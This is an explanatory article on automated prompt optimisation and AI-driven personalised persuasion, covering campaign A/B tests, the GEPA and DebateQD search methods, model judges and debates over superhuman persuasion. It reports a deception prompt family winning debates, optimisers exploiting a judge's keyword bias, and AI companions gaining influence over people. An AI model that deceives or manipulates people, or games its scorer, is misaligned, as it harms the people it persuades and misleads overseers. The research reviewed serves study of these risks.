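# Automated prompt optimisation and personalised persuasion by language models

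## Persuasion experiments, A/B tests and prompts

Automated prompt optimisation uses a program to search for the written instructions (the prompt) that make a language model do a given job best. A language model, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that has been trained on a very large body of text and writes text in reply to text. Personalised persuasion uses facts about a person to tailor an appeal to them. A campaign, charity or advertiser can combine the two by having a model write its appeals, supplying it with each reader's age, politics or stated worries, and having a second program revise the instructions until the appeals work better.

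Before language models, people wrote persuasive messages by hand, a few at a time, and compared them in experiments on voters or customers. Such experiments are still the most direct evidence that a message persuades anybody, and claims about AI persuasion also rely on them. From the same evidence, some researchers expect optimisation to make AI more persuasive than any human, while others expect modest gains on top of modest effects. They disagree about how much optimisation and personalisation each add, whether and how AI outperforms expert human persuaders, and whether the effects hold outside experiments.

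### Measuring a change of mind

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that show the usual design. Each persuadee (the person whose opinion a persuader tries to change) first rated their agreement with a UK policy stance from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with an AI persuader, a human persuader, or a chatbot that discussed a neutral, non-political topic. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Afterwards, the persuadee rated their agreement with the stance again.

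Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in age, party, stubbornness, mood and everything else except the conversation. The control group has a neutral chat. This comparison is necessary because people's answers change when they face the same question twice, as they have second thoughts, click carelessly or guess what the researchers hope to see. The persuasive effect is therefore the shift in average agreement relative to the control group, in percentage points on the 0 to 100 scale. If two groups start level and the persuaded group ends at 58 while the control group ends at 50, the effect is 8 points.

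In these experiments, randomly recruited members of the public moved people's ratings by an average of 4.7 points, and the AI systems moved them by about 14. An average of 5 points could mean that everyone moved by 5, or that one person in ten moved by 50 and the other nine did not move. Nor does it mean that 5% of people switched sides. The number who switch depends on where people started, since a 10-point shift takes someone at 45 past the midpoint but leaves someone at 15 firmly opposed. Participants also give their second rating straight after the conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the same people again five to ten months later, the AI effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

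### A manual A/B test

An A/B test is an experiment that randomly assigns people different versions of a message and compares the results.

1. A copywriter drafts the variants. A charity might open one letter with the story of a single child and another with a national statistic, and keep the rest identical so that the result carries a lesson for the next letter.
2. The team picks an outcome: a rating, a donation, a click. Clicks are plentiful, but they are only a proxy, a cheap measure that stands in for the thing the team really wants.
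3. The team decides on the smallest difference that would change its choice, and works out how many people it needs to detect a difference of that size.
4. Software assigns each person at random to one version, often with a further group that sees something irrelevant.
5. An analyst compares the group averages and checks whether chance could plausibly have produced the gap.
6. The team runs the winner at full scale. If money remains, the copywriter drafts new variants modelled on it and the cycle starts again.

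Facebook has automated the later steps for advertisers, who can supply several texts for one ad. Meta's delivery system then favours the versions that perform best. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes a newer tool in which a language model suggests the variants and the advertiser keeps up to five.

Step three is where the expense comes from. The standard rule of thumb, which Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, set out with its derivation, is

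n = 16 × SD² / difference²

where n is the number of people in each group and SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers scatter around their average. The 16 comes from two conventional tolerances for error. Accepting a 5% risk of announcing a difference that does not exist contributes 1.96, and demanding an 80% chance of catching a real one contributes 0.84. Twice the square of their sum is 15.7, which practitioners round up.

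Suppose answers on a 0 to 100 scale have an SD of 25 points and the team wants to detect a 1-point difference. Then n is 16 × 625 / 1, or 10,000 people per group and 20,000 for the whole test. Detecting a 5-point difference takes only 400 people per group. Detecting a half-point difference takes 40,000 per group, because halving the difference quadruples the number.

The SD of 25 is an illustration, and a good design needs fewer people. Much of the variation in ratings comes from opinions people held before the experiment, and an analyst can adjust for these using an earlier rating. If the earlier and later ratings correlate at 0.8, the number of people needed is multiplied by 1 − 0.8², which reduces it from 10,000 to 3,600. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias*, compared designs across six studies and found that asking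 for people's opinions before the treatment as well as after it raised precision substantially with little or no bias. Many researchers changed their practice as a result, although Jordan, Trexler and Ollerenshaw, in *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, point out that the 2021 paper was the only empirical support for the change before their own replication.

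For online click data, the simple rule can instead give too small a sample, because it treats ten visits by one customer as equal to single visits by ten customers, which carry more information. In a worked example by Zhou and colleagues, the rule gives 1,440 visits per group, while the corrected calculation gives nearly 4,000.

### What campaigns' own tests found

The gain from an A/B test depends on how much the messages actually differ in persuasiveness. The best evidence on these differences comes from *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024), which analysed 146 experiments that US campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020 through Swayable, a company that tests advertisements. The archive covers 617 video ads and more than 500,000 respondents, and it is complete, so campaigns could not withhold unfavourable results. All the ads favoured Democrats,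 and four of the eight authors have a financial interest in Swayable.

Respondents watched either one of the ads or an unrelated public-service video, for example about smoking or texting while driving, and then rated how likely they were to vote for the candidate on a scale of 0 to 100. The average ad moved that rating by 2.3 points in the 2018 races, 1.2 points in the 2020 races below the presidency and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. The true effects of individual ads had standard deviations of 1.4, 0.5 and 0.3 points respectively. (The article's text gives the first of these as 1.5, which *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects.) These differences between ads are tiny in absolute terms but large relative to the average effects, so an ad one standard deviation above average persuades about 50% more people than the average ad.

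A skilled strategist apparently could not reliably pick that ad without a test. Hewitt and colleagues had assistants code the ads for features that academics and consultants argue about, such as negative or positive tone, who delivers the message, anger, enthusiasm and the use of facts. What worked in 2018 often did not work in 2020. Only one of 39 possible effects was significant and in the same direction in every set of elections where they could test it. That effect was that pushier ads improved candidates' favourability in both sets of 2020 races, but pushiness did not consistently predict vote choice.

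So campaigns have to test, and the archive shows how hard that is with realistic sample sizes. The experiments averaged between about 350 and 720 respondents per ad, far fewer than the sample-size rule requires for differences of a point or less. A campaign that airs the top-scoring ad will still do better on average than one that guesses, but part of that ad's lead will be luck. A rough calculation for five ads assumes that their true effects vary as much as in the 2020 presidential race, with 717 respondents per ad and answers with an SD of 25. The top scorer will typically look about 1.2 points better than the average ad but will really be about 0.1 points better. With the wider spread of 2018 and 479 respondents per ad, the apparent lead is about 2.1 points and the real one 1.3. Any method that picks the best of many candidates by a noisy score has this problem, whether people or language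 models wrote the candidates.

Hewitt and colleagues nevertheless conclude that testing is worth the money. They simulated a typical US Senate campaign that gains one vote per $200 of untested advertising and pays $15,000 to produce each ad and $2.50 for each test respondent. If its ads vary as much as those in the archive, the campaign does best by spending 10 to 13% of its media budget on experiments. Testing then adds about 1,600 votes to the 5,000 that a campaign with $1 million would have won with untested ads. A campaign with $5 million gains about 15,200 on top of 25,000, because it can afford more ads and bigger tests.

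These figures depend on the assumption that an ad that does 50% better in a survey also does 50% better on air. The researchers know of no test of this assumption, and they estimate that effects in surveys are about 100 times as large as effects in the field. Campaigns already use survey tests anyway. Swayable tested ads in 6 of the 30 most competitive House races in the 2018 cycle and in 20 of 36 before the 2022 election. Swayable's *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026* says the company worked for the "overwhelming majority" of battleground-district campaigns in 2025, though this is the vendor's own count.

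### The message, the prompt and the weights

A language model cuts the cost of writing a new piece of text in that simulation to almost nothing, but the campaign must still pay each respondent who judges it. The model also lets the campaign adjust more than the wording of an ad.

The most familiar thing to optimise is the message itself. A team or a model writes fifty versions of a fundraising letter, and a test selects one. The result is a fixed text, and the process has to start over for the next letter.

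A prompt is the written instructions and information that a language model receives before it produces its text. Prompts can be very short. Jiang and colleagues report that Meta prepared training examples for its ad-writing tool by having writers and a larger model rework existing ads under instructions such as "make actionable" and "pose as a question". Prompts can also set a strategy for a whole conversation. In the attitude experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, every AI persuader was prompted to persuade by providing information. Personal facts about the reader usually go in the prompt too. Changing a prompt alters every message the model then writes. In a live conversation, each reply depends on what the persuadee has just typed, so there is no fixed message to test in advance. Anyone with ordinary access to a model can rewrite its prompt and compare the results, and a prompt optimiser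 is a program that automates this rewriting and scoring.

The deepest level that can be changed is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to any prompt. Changing them in a finished model is called post-training, and it requires access to the weights, suitable data and a lot of computing. Meta did this with click records. Jiang and colleagues collected cases in which an advertiser had run several texts with the same image and audience, then paired the texts and marked the one with more clicks per view as better. They used these pairs to train a reward model, which predicts how well a text will score. They then scored the ad-writing model's texts with the reward model and adjusted its weights to favour high-scoring texts, with penalties for long texts and for straying too far from the original model. In a ten-week A/B test on almost 35,000 advertisers, those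 who had the retrained model got 6.7% more clicks per view than those who had a version trained only to imitate good ads. This gain is relative, so it would raise a click rate of 3.0% to 3.2%. It is also a gain in clicks, which Jiang and colleagues treat as a stand-in for purchases.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports that prompting raised the persuasiveness of AI by as much as 27% and post-training by as much as 51%. These percentages are relative increases, not points on the agreement scale, so they would add 2.7 and 5.1 points to an effect of 10 points. The methods can be combined, since a retrained model still needs a prompt and a reward model can still pick the best of several drafts.

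### Two meanings of "superhuman"

People often mean different things by "superhuman persuasion". In the weaker sense, AI persuasion is *expert-surpassing*, which means its average effect is larger than that of skilled human persuaders on the same task, even if only by a few points. An experiment can settle this directly, at least for the experts, medium and topics it includes.

The stronger sense is *qualitatively superhuman* persuasion, influence of a size or kind that no human achieves. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks from its models, included a threshold of this sort. The "Critical" level for persuasion, quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, required content persuasive enough "to convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" that goes against their interests. OpenAI has since moved persuasion out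 of the framework and, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, handles it through usage rules and investigations of misuse.

A system can meet the weaker standard and fall well short of the stronger one. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of persuadees who began opposed to the stance supported it after talking to the AI, against 24 to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders. The AI did much better than people, but about half of the opponents still did not support the stance, on policy questions where agreeing had no consequences for them.

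## How a language model searches for a better prompt

A prompt optimiser works like repeated A/B testing, with a language model instead of a copywriter writing each new version. Someone supplies a starting prompt, often a single line, along with a set of example tasks and a way of scoring the results. The program runs the model with that prompt on some of the tasks and scores the output. It then passes the prompt, the output and the scores to a language model, which writes a revised prompt. The program runs and scores the revision, keeps it if it scores better, and repeats the process until the budget runs out. The budget is usually a number of rollouts, each consisting of one run on one task and the scoring of the result.

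For persuasion, a task could be a conversation with one person about one topic, and the score could be how far that person's opinion moved. The optimisers described below worked on problems with known answers or had another language model play the audience, so none of them was scored on how far a real person's opinion moved.

### From lists of candidates to written criticism

Early methods needed access to a model's internals. AutoPrompt, for example, used gradients (calculations of how a small change in the input would change the output) to find trigger words, which were often gibberish to a human reader. *Explore More, Validate Less* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) traces how later methods moved to ordinary language. Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE) gave a language model examples of a task and had it propose instructions that would produce the right answers. Optimization by Prompting (OPRO) added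 a record of earlier instructions and their scores, which the model receives before it proposes new ones.

ProTeGi does a kind of "gradient descent" in text. Real gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, calculates which small change to the weights would reduce the error and then makes that change. ProTeGi has a language model read cases that the prompt got wrong, criticise the prompt, and edit it to address the criticism. The resemblance is loose, since no calculus is involved, but the criticism, like a gradient, gives a direction for the next change. Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt instead use methods based on evolution, in which a model writes mutated versions of a population of prompts and the higher-scoring ones are kept.

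These methods differ mainly in how much information the model gets about a failure. A score of 0 shows that a prompt failed on some case, but a written account of the failure may also show why, so the model can address the cause in its next revision.

### GEPA, step by step

GEPA (Genetic-Pareto; Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) combines the evolving population with the written criticism in the following loop.

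1. The program splits the example tasks into a feedback set and a validation set. It scores the starting prompt on the validation set and puts it in a pool.
2. It picks a parent prompt from the pool.
3. It runs the parent on a handful of feedback tasks and saves the whole record: the inputs, the model's reasoning, the outputs, the scores, and any explanation that comes with a score, such as a list of requirements the output failed to meet.
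4. A language model reads this record next to the parent prompt, works out in words what went wrong, and writes a revised prompt.
5. The program runs the revision on the same handful of tasks. If the average score does not rise, it throws the revision away.
6. If the score does rise, the program tests the revision on the full validation set, adds it to the pool, and returns to step 2.

When the budget is gone, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the validation set.

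One system that Agrawal and colleagues optimised answers questions by searching for documents twice. The starting prompt for the second search contained only an instruction to write a query from the question and a summary of the first results. The optimised prompt was about a page long. It instructed the model to search for what was still missing, because the first search usually covers only one of the things the question is about. For instance, if the summary describes a small parish and the question asks for the population of the wider region, the model should search for the region. The optimisation program derived these instructions from records of failed searches.

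In step 2, GEPA chooses the parent from a Pareto frontier of prompts, because always revising the prompt with the best average tends to get the search stuck on one approach. For each validation case, GEPA notes which prompts have the best score. Suppose there are four cases. Prompt A solves cases 1, 2 and 3, prompt B solves cases 1 and 2, and prompt C solves only case 4. GEPA drops B, because A does at least as well on every case and better on case 3. No other prompt beats A or C in this way, so those two form the Pareto frontier. GEPA then picks one of them at random, in proportion to the number of cases on which each has the best score, so A has a three in four chance and C has a one in four chance. C has a poor average, but it contains something that works on case 4, and a descendant may combine that with A's strengths. If the cases were different kinds of persuadee, a prompt that worked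 only on the most stubborn ones would stay in the pool for the same reason.

GEPA's rule for choosing which prompt to revise accounted for about half of its gain on four tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small model with open weights. Using the rule raised the average score by 12 points over the starting prompts, while revising only the current best prompt raised it by 6.

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with two other methods. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, adjusts a model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. MIPROv2, an earlier prompt optimiser, jointly chooses the prompt's instructions and worked examples. The table gives average scores over six tasks, in percent.

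| Method | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompts | 45.2 | 53.0 |
| GRPO | 48.9 | not compared |
| MIPROv2 | 47.8 | 58.7 |
| GEPA | 54.9 | 65.2 |

GRPO used 24,000 rollouts per task, while GEPA used about 3,900 on average, most of them for validation. GEPA scored higher on five of the six tasks. The exception was AIME 2025, a set of competition maths problems, where GRPO scored 38% and GEPA 32%. Prompts that GEPA had optimised for Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9 points without further changes, compared with 12 points for prompts optimised on GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

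None of the six tasks involved persuasion. Two were maths, and the others were answering questions from several documents, checking claims, following precise instructions, and getting help from an outside model without leaking private information. A program can check most of these against an answer key or a list of rules, but there is no answer key for a change of opinion. The useful explanations that GEPA relies on are also harder to get, because people often cannot tell what changed their minds.

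### Successors and an independent test

Subsequent work in 2026 has mostly tried to make better use of each rollout. Zhou and Cheng separated writing prompts from validating them. Their program builds a pool of 100 prompts using only quick checks on a few questions, then freezes the pool and fully tests 20 of the prompts. GEPA, in their set-up, needed 30 full tests. One or the other of the method's two versions came out ahead in seven of ten comparisons. One version chose the 20 finalists at random, and the other used a small neural network to predict their scores. Neither version was consistently better than the other, which suggests that predicting the scores helped little, even on tasks with clear answers.

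*AdaGEPA* (Chen, Wang and Chen, 2026) changes step 3 by replacing at most one task in each handful with one that targets a known weakness of the parent prompt. With the same number of rollouts, this gave higher average validation scores than GEPA's default across six benchmarks. In a study of dialogue systems, prompts found with half the budget did better on new dialogues than those the default found with the full budget.

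GEPA's results are less encouraging when outside researchers test it. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) ran it on two newer models that reason before they answer. On 250 maths problems, it raised accuracy from 82.8% to 90.4% for one model and from 85.2% to 90.8% for the other. It improved neither model on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark on which Agrawal and colleagues had reported a gain of 20 points or more, and for one model it returned the starting prompt unchanged. The two HotpotQA set-ups differ, since Giummarra and colleagues gave the model the relevant paragraphs mixed with irrelevant ones, while Agrawal and colleagues made it search. Still, the most likely explanation is that a prompt can only help where the model was doing badly because it lacked instructions, and the newer models already did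 this task well with a one-line prompt.

Picking the best of many prompts by a noisy score has the same problem as picking the best campaign ad, and Giummarra and colleagues also estimated its size. If none of the k candidates is really better than the starting prompt, the best of them will still appear to be better by roughly

apparent gain = (SD / √n) × √(2 ln k)

where n is the number of validation cases, SD is the standard deviation across cases of the difference between the candidate's score and the starting prompt's, and ln is the natural logarithm. In one HotpotQA run, GEPA fully tested 9 candidates on 100 cases, with an SD of 18.1 points. The formula gives 1.81 × 2.1, or 3.8 points. GEPA's gain on the validation set was 1.3 points, well within that range, and on fresh questions it turned into a loss of 0.8, too small to distinguish from no change. In a maths run the formula gave 3.4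 points, GEPA gained 6.0, and the improvement held up on new problems. A rival optimiser called SkillOpt did worse. With one of the models it raised the score on its own selection questions from 62.0 to 77.6, and on new questions the score fell by 3.2 points.

The formula is rough and tends to overstate the effect of luck, but it shows how much chance could distort a persuasion search on real people. Suppose an optimiser tries 20 equally good prompts on 100 people each, and people's answers have an SD of 25 points. By the formula, the winner would appear about 6 points better than it is, and an exact calculation gives 4.7 points. The entire effect that ordinary members of the public had in the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues happened to be 4.7 points too.

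### DebateQD: evolving prompts that persuade

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) applies the evolutionary loop to persuasion. Its program, DebateQD, evolves instructions for debaters. Two copies of a language model read the same story and defend opposite answers to a question about it. A third copy acts as judge. It reads the arguments but not the story, and picks the answer it finds better supported. A debater counts as persuasive if the judge picks its answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

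The search starts from 35 short prompts, five in each of seven families: rationality, social proof, authority, liking, emotional appeal, deception, and deliberately inept persuasion. The "QD" in the name stands for quality-diversity, a type of search that maintains several kinds of solution while improving each. Prompts from different families compete with each other, but the search selects which prompts to keep within each family, so no family can disappear because another does better.

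In each generation, the 35 prompts compete in a Swiss tournament, where each round pairs a prompt with the closest-ranked opponent it has not yet met. Six rounds take about 100 matches, compared with 595 if every prompt met every other. Each match consists of four debates, one for each combination of side (right or wrong answer) and speaking order. The prompt that the judge favoured more strongly across all four debates wins the match.

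The results give each prompt an Elo rating, also taken from chess. The expected share of wins for prompt A against prompt B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. If A has a rating of 600 and B of 400, the exponent is −200/400, or −0.5. Ten to that power is 0.316, so E is 1/1.316, and A should win 76% of the time. Now suppose that A actually wins only 60%. The two ratings are then too far apart, since a 60% share corresponds to a gap of about 70 points. Chess federations correct ratings a little after every game. DebateQD starts every prompt at 400 and adjusts all the ratings together until the squared differences between expected and actual results, averaged over all the matches, are as small as possible. In the example that squared difference is (0.76 − 0.60)², or about 0.026, and narrowing the gap towards 70 points reduces it.

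The program then deletes the lower-rated half of each family except the inept one. A language model reads the surviving prompts and writes new ones in the same style to replace the deleted ones, and the next tournament begins. This repeats for 20 generations. In the inept family, the program deletes the best prompts instead, to check that the ratings measure something.

In the example run that Reedi and colleagues describe, the average prompt rating rose by 100 to 150 points in the first five generations, as the weakest prompts dropped out, and more slowly after that. The inept family of prompts fell below 300. The rationality family led for most of the run and passed 750 by generation 16, but the deception family overtook it in the last two generations. This single run used the smallest of three models and 100 questions, so it is weak evidence that deception eventually wins.

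Evolving prompts through tournaments also worked better than just writing many of them. Reedi and colleagues had a model write the same total number of prompts from examples, without tournaments to guide the process. Leaving out the inept family, these prompts had an average rating of 412, compared with 544 for the evolved ones. If the two sets of ratings share a scale, the average evolved prompt would win about 68% of its debates against the average unselected one. The evolved prompts were also much longer. In a run with the largest model, prompts in the rationality family grew from about 10 words to more than 200. Longer instructions may be better, but Reedi and colleagues point out that model judges are known to prefer longer answers. They had capped each argument at 150 words partly to limit this bias.

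Reedi and colleagues were mainly interested in reasoning. They ran a second version of the search that rewarded pairs of prompts for leading the judge to the correct answer. The resulting prompts often did noticeably worse on new questions than on the training questions. In most conditions this drop was smaller for the prompts evolved to persuade, by as much as 14 percentage points when the small model had only three training questions.

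DebateQD provides limited evidence about persuading people. Its judge was a Qwen2.5 model rather than a person, and came from the same family as the debaters and the model that wrote the new prompts. The judge had no prior position on the question and no information about the story beyond what the debaters provided. Elo ratings also only rank prompts against others in the pool, so a 200-point gain doesn't show how far a prompt would move a person's opinion on a 0 to 100 scale, or whether it would have any effect.

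### What people cost as scorers

A search selects for prompts that raise its score, so with a bad scorer, a better algorithm only finds the wrong prompts sooner. The choice of scorer therefore matters more than the choice between GEPA and other search algorithms.

The most trustworthy scorer for persuasion is a randomised experiment on people, but it is too expensive to run inside the loop. If each rollout were one of the 14-minute conversations in the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, an average GEPA run would take more than 900 hours of people's time, and the scores would still be very noisy. Detecting a 5-point difference takes 400 people per prompt, so testing 30 prompts would take 12,000 people and cost $30,000 at the $2.50 per respondent that Hewitt and colleagues assumed for ad tests. Detecting 1-point differences would take 300,000 people and cost $750,000. Asking for people's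 opinions beforehand could cut these figures by almost two thirds, but long conversations cost more than watching an ad. The search would also have to wait for a fresh sample at every step.

Models are far cheaper to use than people. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, a 2025 paper on how models shift each other's beliefs, describes 135,000 runs per model with 18 invented personas and calls that scale infeasible with human annotators.

 

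A model can do the scoring in two ways. As a judge, it reads a message or a debate and gives a verdict on how persuasive it is. As a simulated audience, it plays a persuadee with a certain age, politics and starting opinion, and reports that person's view before and after the message. (A third option is a reward model trained on records of real behaviour, like the one Meta built from clicks.)

### How well models stand in for people

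Judging persuasiveness is hard for people too, and model judges do fairly well by comparison. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports a test in which pairs of people agreed on which of two arguments was more persuasive only 56% of the time, when chance would give 50%. A model judge matched the majority of the human raters 72% of the time, though the two figures are not directly comparable because a majority is steadier than any one person. A fairer comparison takes one rater out of the group and measures how often that person and the model each agree with the remaining raters. The model agreed at least as often as the person did in 84% of cases. A less favourable result comes from a 2024 study by Durmus and others, cited in Cheng and You's *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), in which models' persuasiveness scores did not correlate well with people's.

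The arguments people call persuasive may also differ from the ones that change their minds. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, came closer to measuring real changes of mind by using ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite counterarguments and publicly mark the replies that changed their view. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies to the same post, one that had changed the poster's mind and one that had not. Eight models then played the poster and judged whether each reply would have changed their view. They were wrong 41 to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.08 to 0.18, and GPT-5.5 scored highest.

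Some of this error is unavoidable, since nobody can predict a stranger's reaction from one post with much accuracy. But the errors were also systematic, which is a greater worry for a prompt search. The models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. They also preferred replies that stayed close to the original post, while people were more often persuaded by replies that brought in new material. The models agreed with each other considerably more than with the humans, so a panel of model judges would repeat much of the same mistake.

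This casts some doubt on DebateQD's late turn to deception. The deception prompts that Reedi and colleagues print had drifted towards claims of expertise and broad agreement, which are signs of credibility. Their judge was an older Qwen model, and Chen and colleagues also tested Qwen models. The deception prompts may have won because such claims are generally persuasive, or only because they persuade Qwen models.

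The case for simulated audiences is stronger when the aim is to predict averages over many people. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) cites another 2024 paper by Hewitt and others, which found that GPT-4 could predict the direction and relative strength of effects in a wide range of social science experiments, including unpublished ones, often more reliably than human experts. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) cites a review of more than 100 simulation studies, which found that simulations often get the direction of an effect right but are much less reliable about its size. In one study, simulated readers exaggerated the effect of rewriting headlines. In another, on headline tests by the website Upworthy, raw model outputs recovered only 39% of the real effect. In a third, simulated customers voiced half as much resistance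 as real people who had decided not to buy.

A prompt search only needs to find the best prompt, so predicted effects can be the wrong size as long as they are in the right order. The order is harder to predict when the prompts are similar. The experiments that GPT-4 predicted well covered very different treatments, but an optimiser in its later rounds compares near-identical prompts. The differences between these may be as small as those between campaign ads, whose true effects varied by 0.3 to 1.4 points. Simulations are also weaker on subgroups than on whole populations, which is a problem for tailoring messages because tailoring depends on how people differ. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reviews a dispute in which Argyle and others found that models given demographic profiles could reproduce overall patterns in US political surveys, while Bisbee and others found that the same approach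 misrepresents how much people differ, both overall and within groups.

Researchers who build simulated audiences check them against people, but the checks often don't measure persuasion. Cheng and You had 45 people read transcripts of a model persuading a simulated listener and assess the listener's decisions. The readers found that the listener's beliefs mostly changed in reasonable directions and by reasonable amounts, but they might not have reacted the same way themselves. *Ψ-Bench* (2026) went further and tested the same AI persuader on real people and on simulations built from their profiles. The persuader scored 7.85 with the people and 7.50 with the simulations. A model judge gave both scores, so the close match could partly reflect the judge's bias toward certain kinds of conversation.

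One way to improve a simulated audience is to make it less uniform. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) note that large models tend to update their beliefs roughly as probability theory recommends, whereas people often cling to earlier opinions, overreact to evidence or believe what suits them. They wrote equations for several of these habits and trained small models to follow them, using evidence from historical London criminal trials. A persuader trained on this mixed audience shifted beliefs by 2.5 to 12% more than one trained only on ideally rational listeners, even when it faced GPT-5-mini, which it had not trained against. Because that listener was also a model, the gain on people is unknown.

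In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models use eleven different strategies to try to persuade other models of false factual claims. The best strategy depended on the listening model and the subject of the claim. Persuasion succeeded less often when the researchers reworded the question they used to check the listener's belief. A search that tests prompts on one simulated listener can therefore produce prompts that are fitted to that listener's quirks and to the wording of the test.

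### When the search exploits the scorer

Some flaws in a scorer are harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the simplest example, a scorer that adds the same amount to every score. The ranking is still correct, so the search finds what it should. An error does damage when it is larger for some outputs than others, because the search can then raise the score by producing more of the outputs that the scorer overrates. This requires no understanding of the flaw, since the search only has to keep what scores well.

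An earlier paper by Wahi, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), gives an example. A prompt optimiser was improving a system that had to identify defects and explain its reasoning, and a model judge scored the explanations. The judge gave a lot of weight to certain keywords, so the optimiser changed the prompt to make every explanation open with a stock passage full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. Wahi is the only source for this case, but something similar could happen in persuasion. A judge that overrates credentials would steer the search towards prompts that pile up credentials, and the scores would keep rising after real readers had stopped caring about them.

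Calibrating the judge against human ratings is of limited help. In the same paper, a judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 cases used to tune it, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54. The judge's prompt had overfitted, just as an optimised prompt can. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop et al., 2026) proposes re-tuning the judge as new human feedback comes in. This stops an old flaw from lasting forever, though the search may find a new one between updates.

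The more dependable safeguard is to keep some human evidence out of the search. A team can run the optimiser on model scores for as long as it likes, then test the winning prompt and the original on people who had no part in the search. With 400 people per prompt, again at $2.50 each, this costs about $2,000, compared with $30,000 for using people during the search. A test of this size would reliably detect a true gain of 5 points but would probably miss a gain of 1 point.

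## Three answers to whether optimisation makes persuasion superhuman

Even with a perfect scorer, a prompt search is limited by how persuasive a message can be, and researchers and commentators disagree about where that limit lies. On the superhuman view, enough trials and enough knowledge of each person will produce a kind of influence that no human has. On the incremental view, optimisation adds a little to effects that are already small, because most people aren't listening and those who are rarely change their minds. On the volume view, AI already beats expert persuaders in conversation, and its power comes from how much it can write, how little that costs and who controls it.

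### The superhuman view

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on social media in October 2023 that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence" (Lee, 2023, *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*, Fox News). The one-sentence post gave no reasons.

Machines are forecast to master persuasion early, although changing minds seems to take more understanding of people than most tasks do. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay from the GPT-3 era that draws heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman, explains why this could happen. Machine learning works best on tasks with short attempts and plentiful results. A conversation takes minutes, and the persuader can ask for the other person's opinion as soon as it ends. A model learning to run a company would have to wait months to find out how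 its plans had turned out.

The essay also estimates what practice would cost. At $20 an hour, $100 million pays for 30 million ten-minute chats with real people. By the rule of thumb for A/B tests, that is enough to compare 3,000 prompts and detect one-point differences, if answers have an SD of 25 points. By comparison, Hewitt and colleagues' campaign archive holds 617 ads.

A company can also combine what the copies of its model learn from millions of conversations and update every copy at once, whereas a salesman learns from his own customers. *what will gpt 2030 look like*, a 2023 forecast that credits this argument to the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, estimates that a million copies learning at human speed would gain about 2,500 years of experience a day. If a developer directed that learning at human behaviour, the model could draw on thousands of years of practice to manipulate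 people. This assumes that the developer keeps retraining the model on live conversations. A prompt optimiser is more modest because it changes only the prompt, although a winning prompt can also be used in every conversation at once.

More practice might only make a system as persuasive as a very good salesman. For its influence to be of a new kind, there must be strategies that people have never been able to use. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools* compares these to a complex engine design, which fails until somebody has refined it through many trials. A persuasion strategy might likewise work only in one exact version on one type of person. No human gets enough attempts to find that version, but a system with records of millions of conversations with similar people might find it. The argument is coherent and explains why humans would have missed such strategies, but it provides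 no evidence that they exist.

Optimisation might also make persuasion superhuman without finding any new strategies. Most people are susceptible to somebody, whether a preacher, a politician or a charming friend, though no single persuader works on everyone. A model that could imitate all of them, and knew which one to imitate for each person, might persuade most people most of the time. But some of a persuader's effect comes from who they are, and the same words may be less persuasive when people know or suspect that a machine wrote them.

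To choose the right approach, a persuader needs to know about the person it is trying to persuade. Reason's *AI Chatbots Might Already Be Better Than Humans at Debating* (2025) quotes a warning from researchers who ran a 2025 debate experiment with GPT-4 that malicious groups could use people's digital traces to build "persuasive machines capable of adapting to individual targets". *Risks from AI persuasion* puts more weight on time spent with each person. Friends and partners probably influence people's views far more than any advertisement does, but a campaign can't give a million people a human friend each. An AI companion or assistant could spend months with each person. It would not need to change anyone's mind permanently, so long as people trusted it above other sources and came back before the effect wore off.

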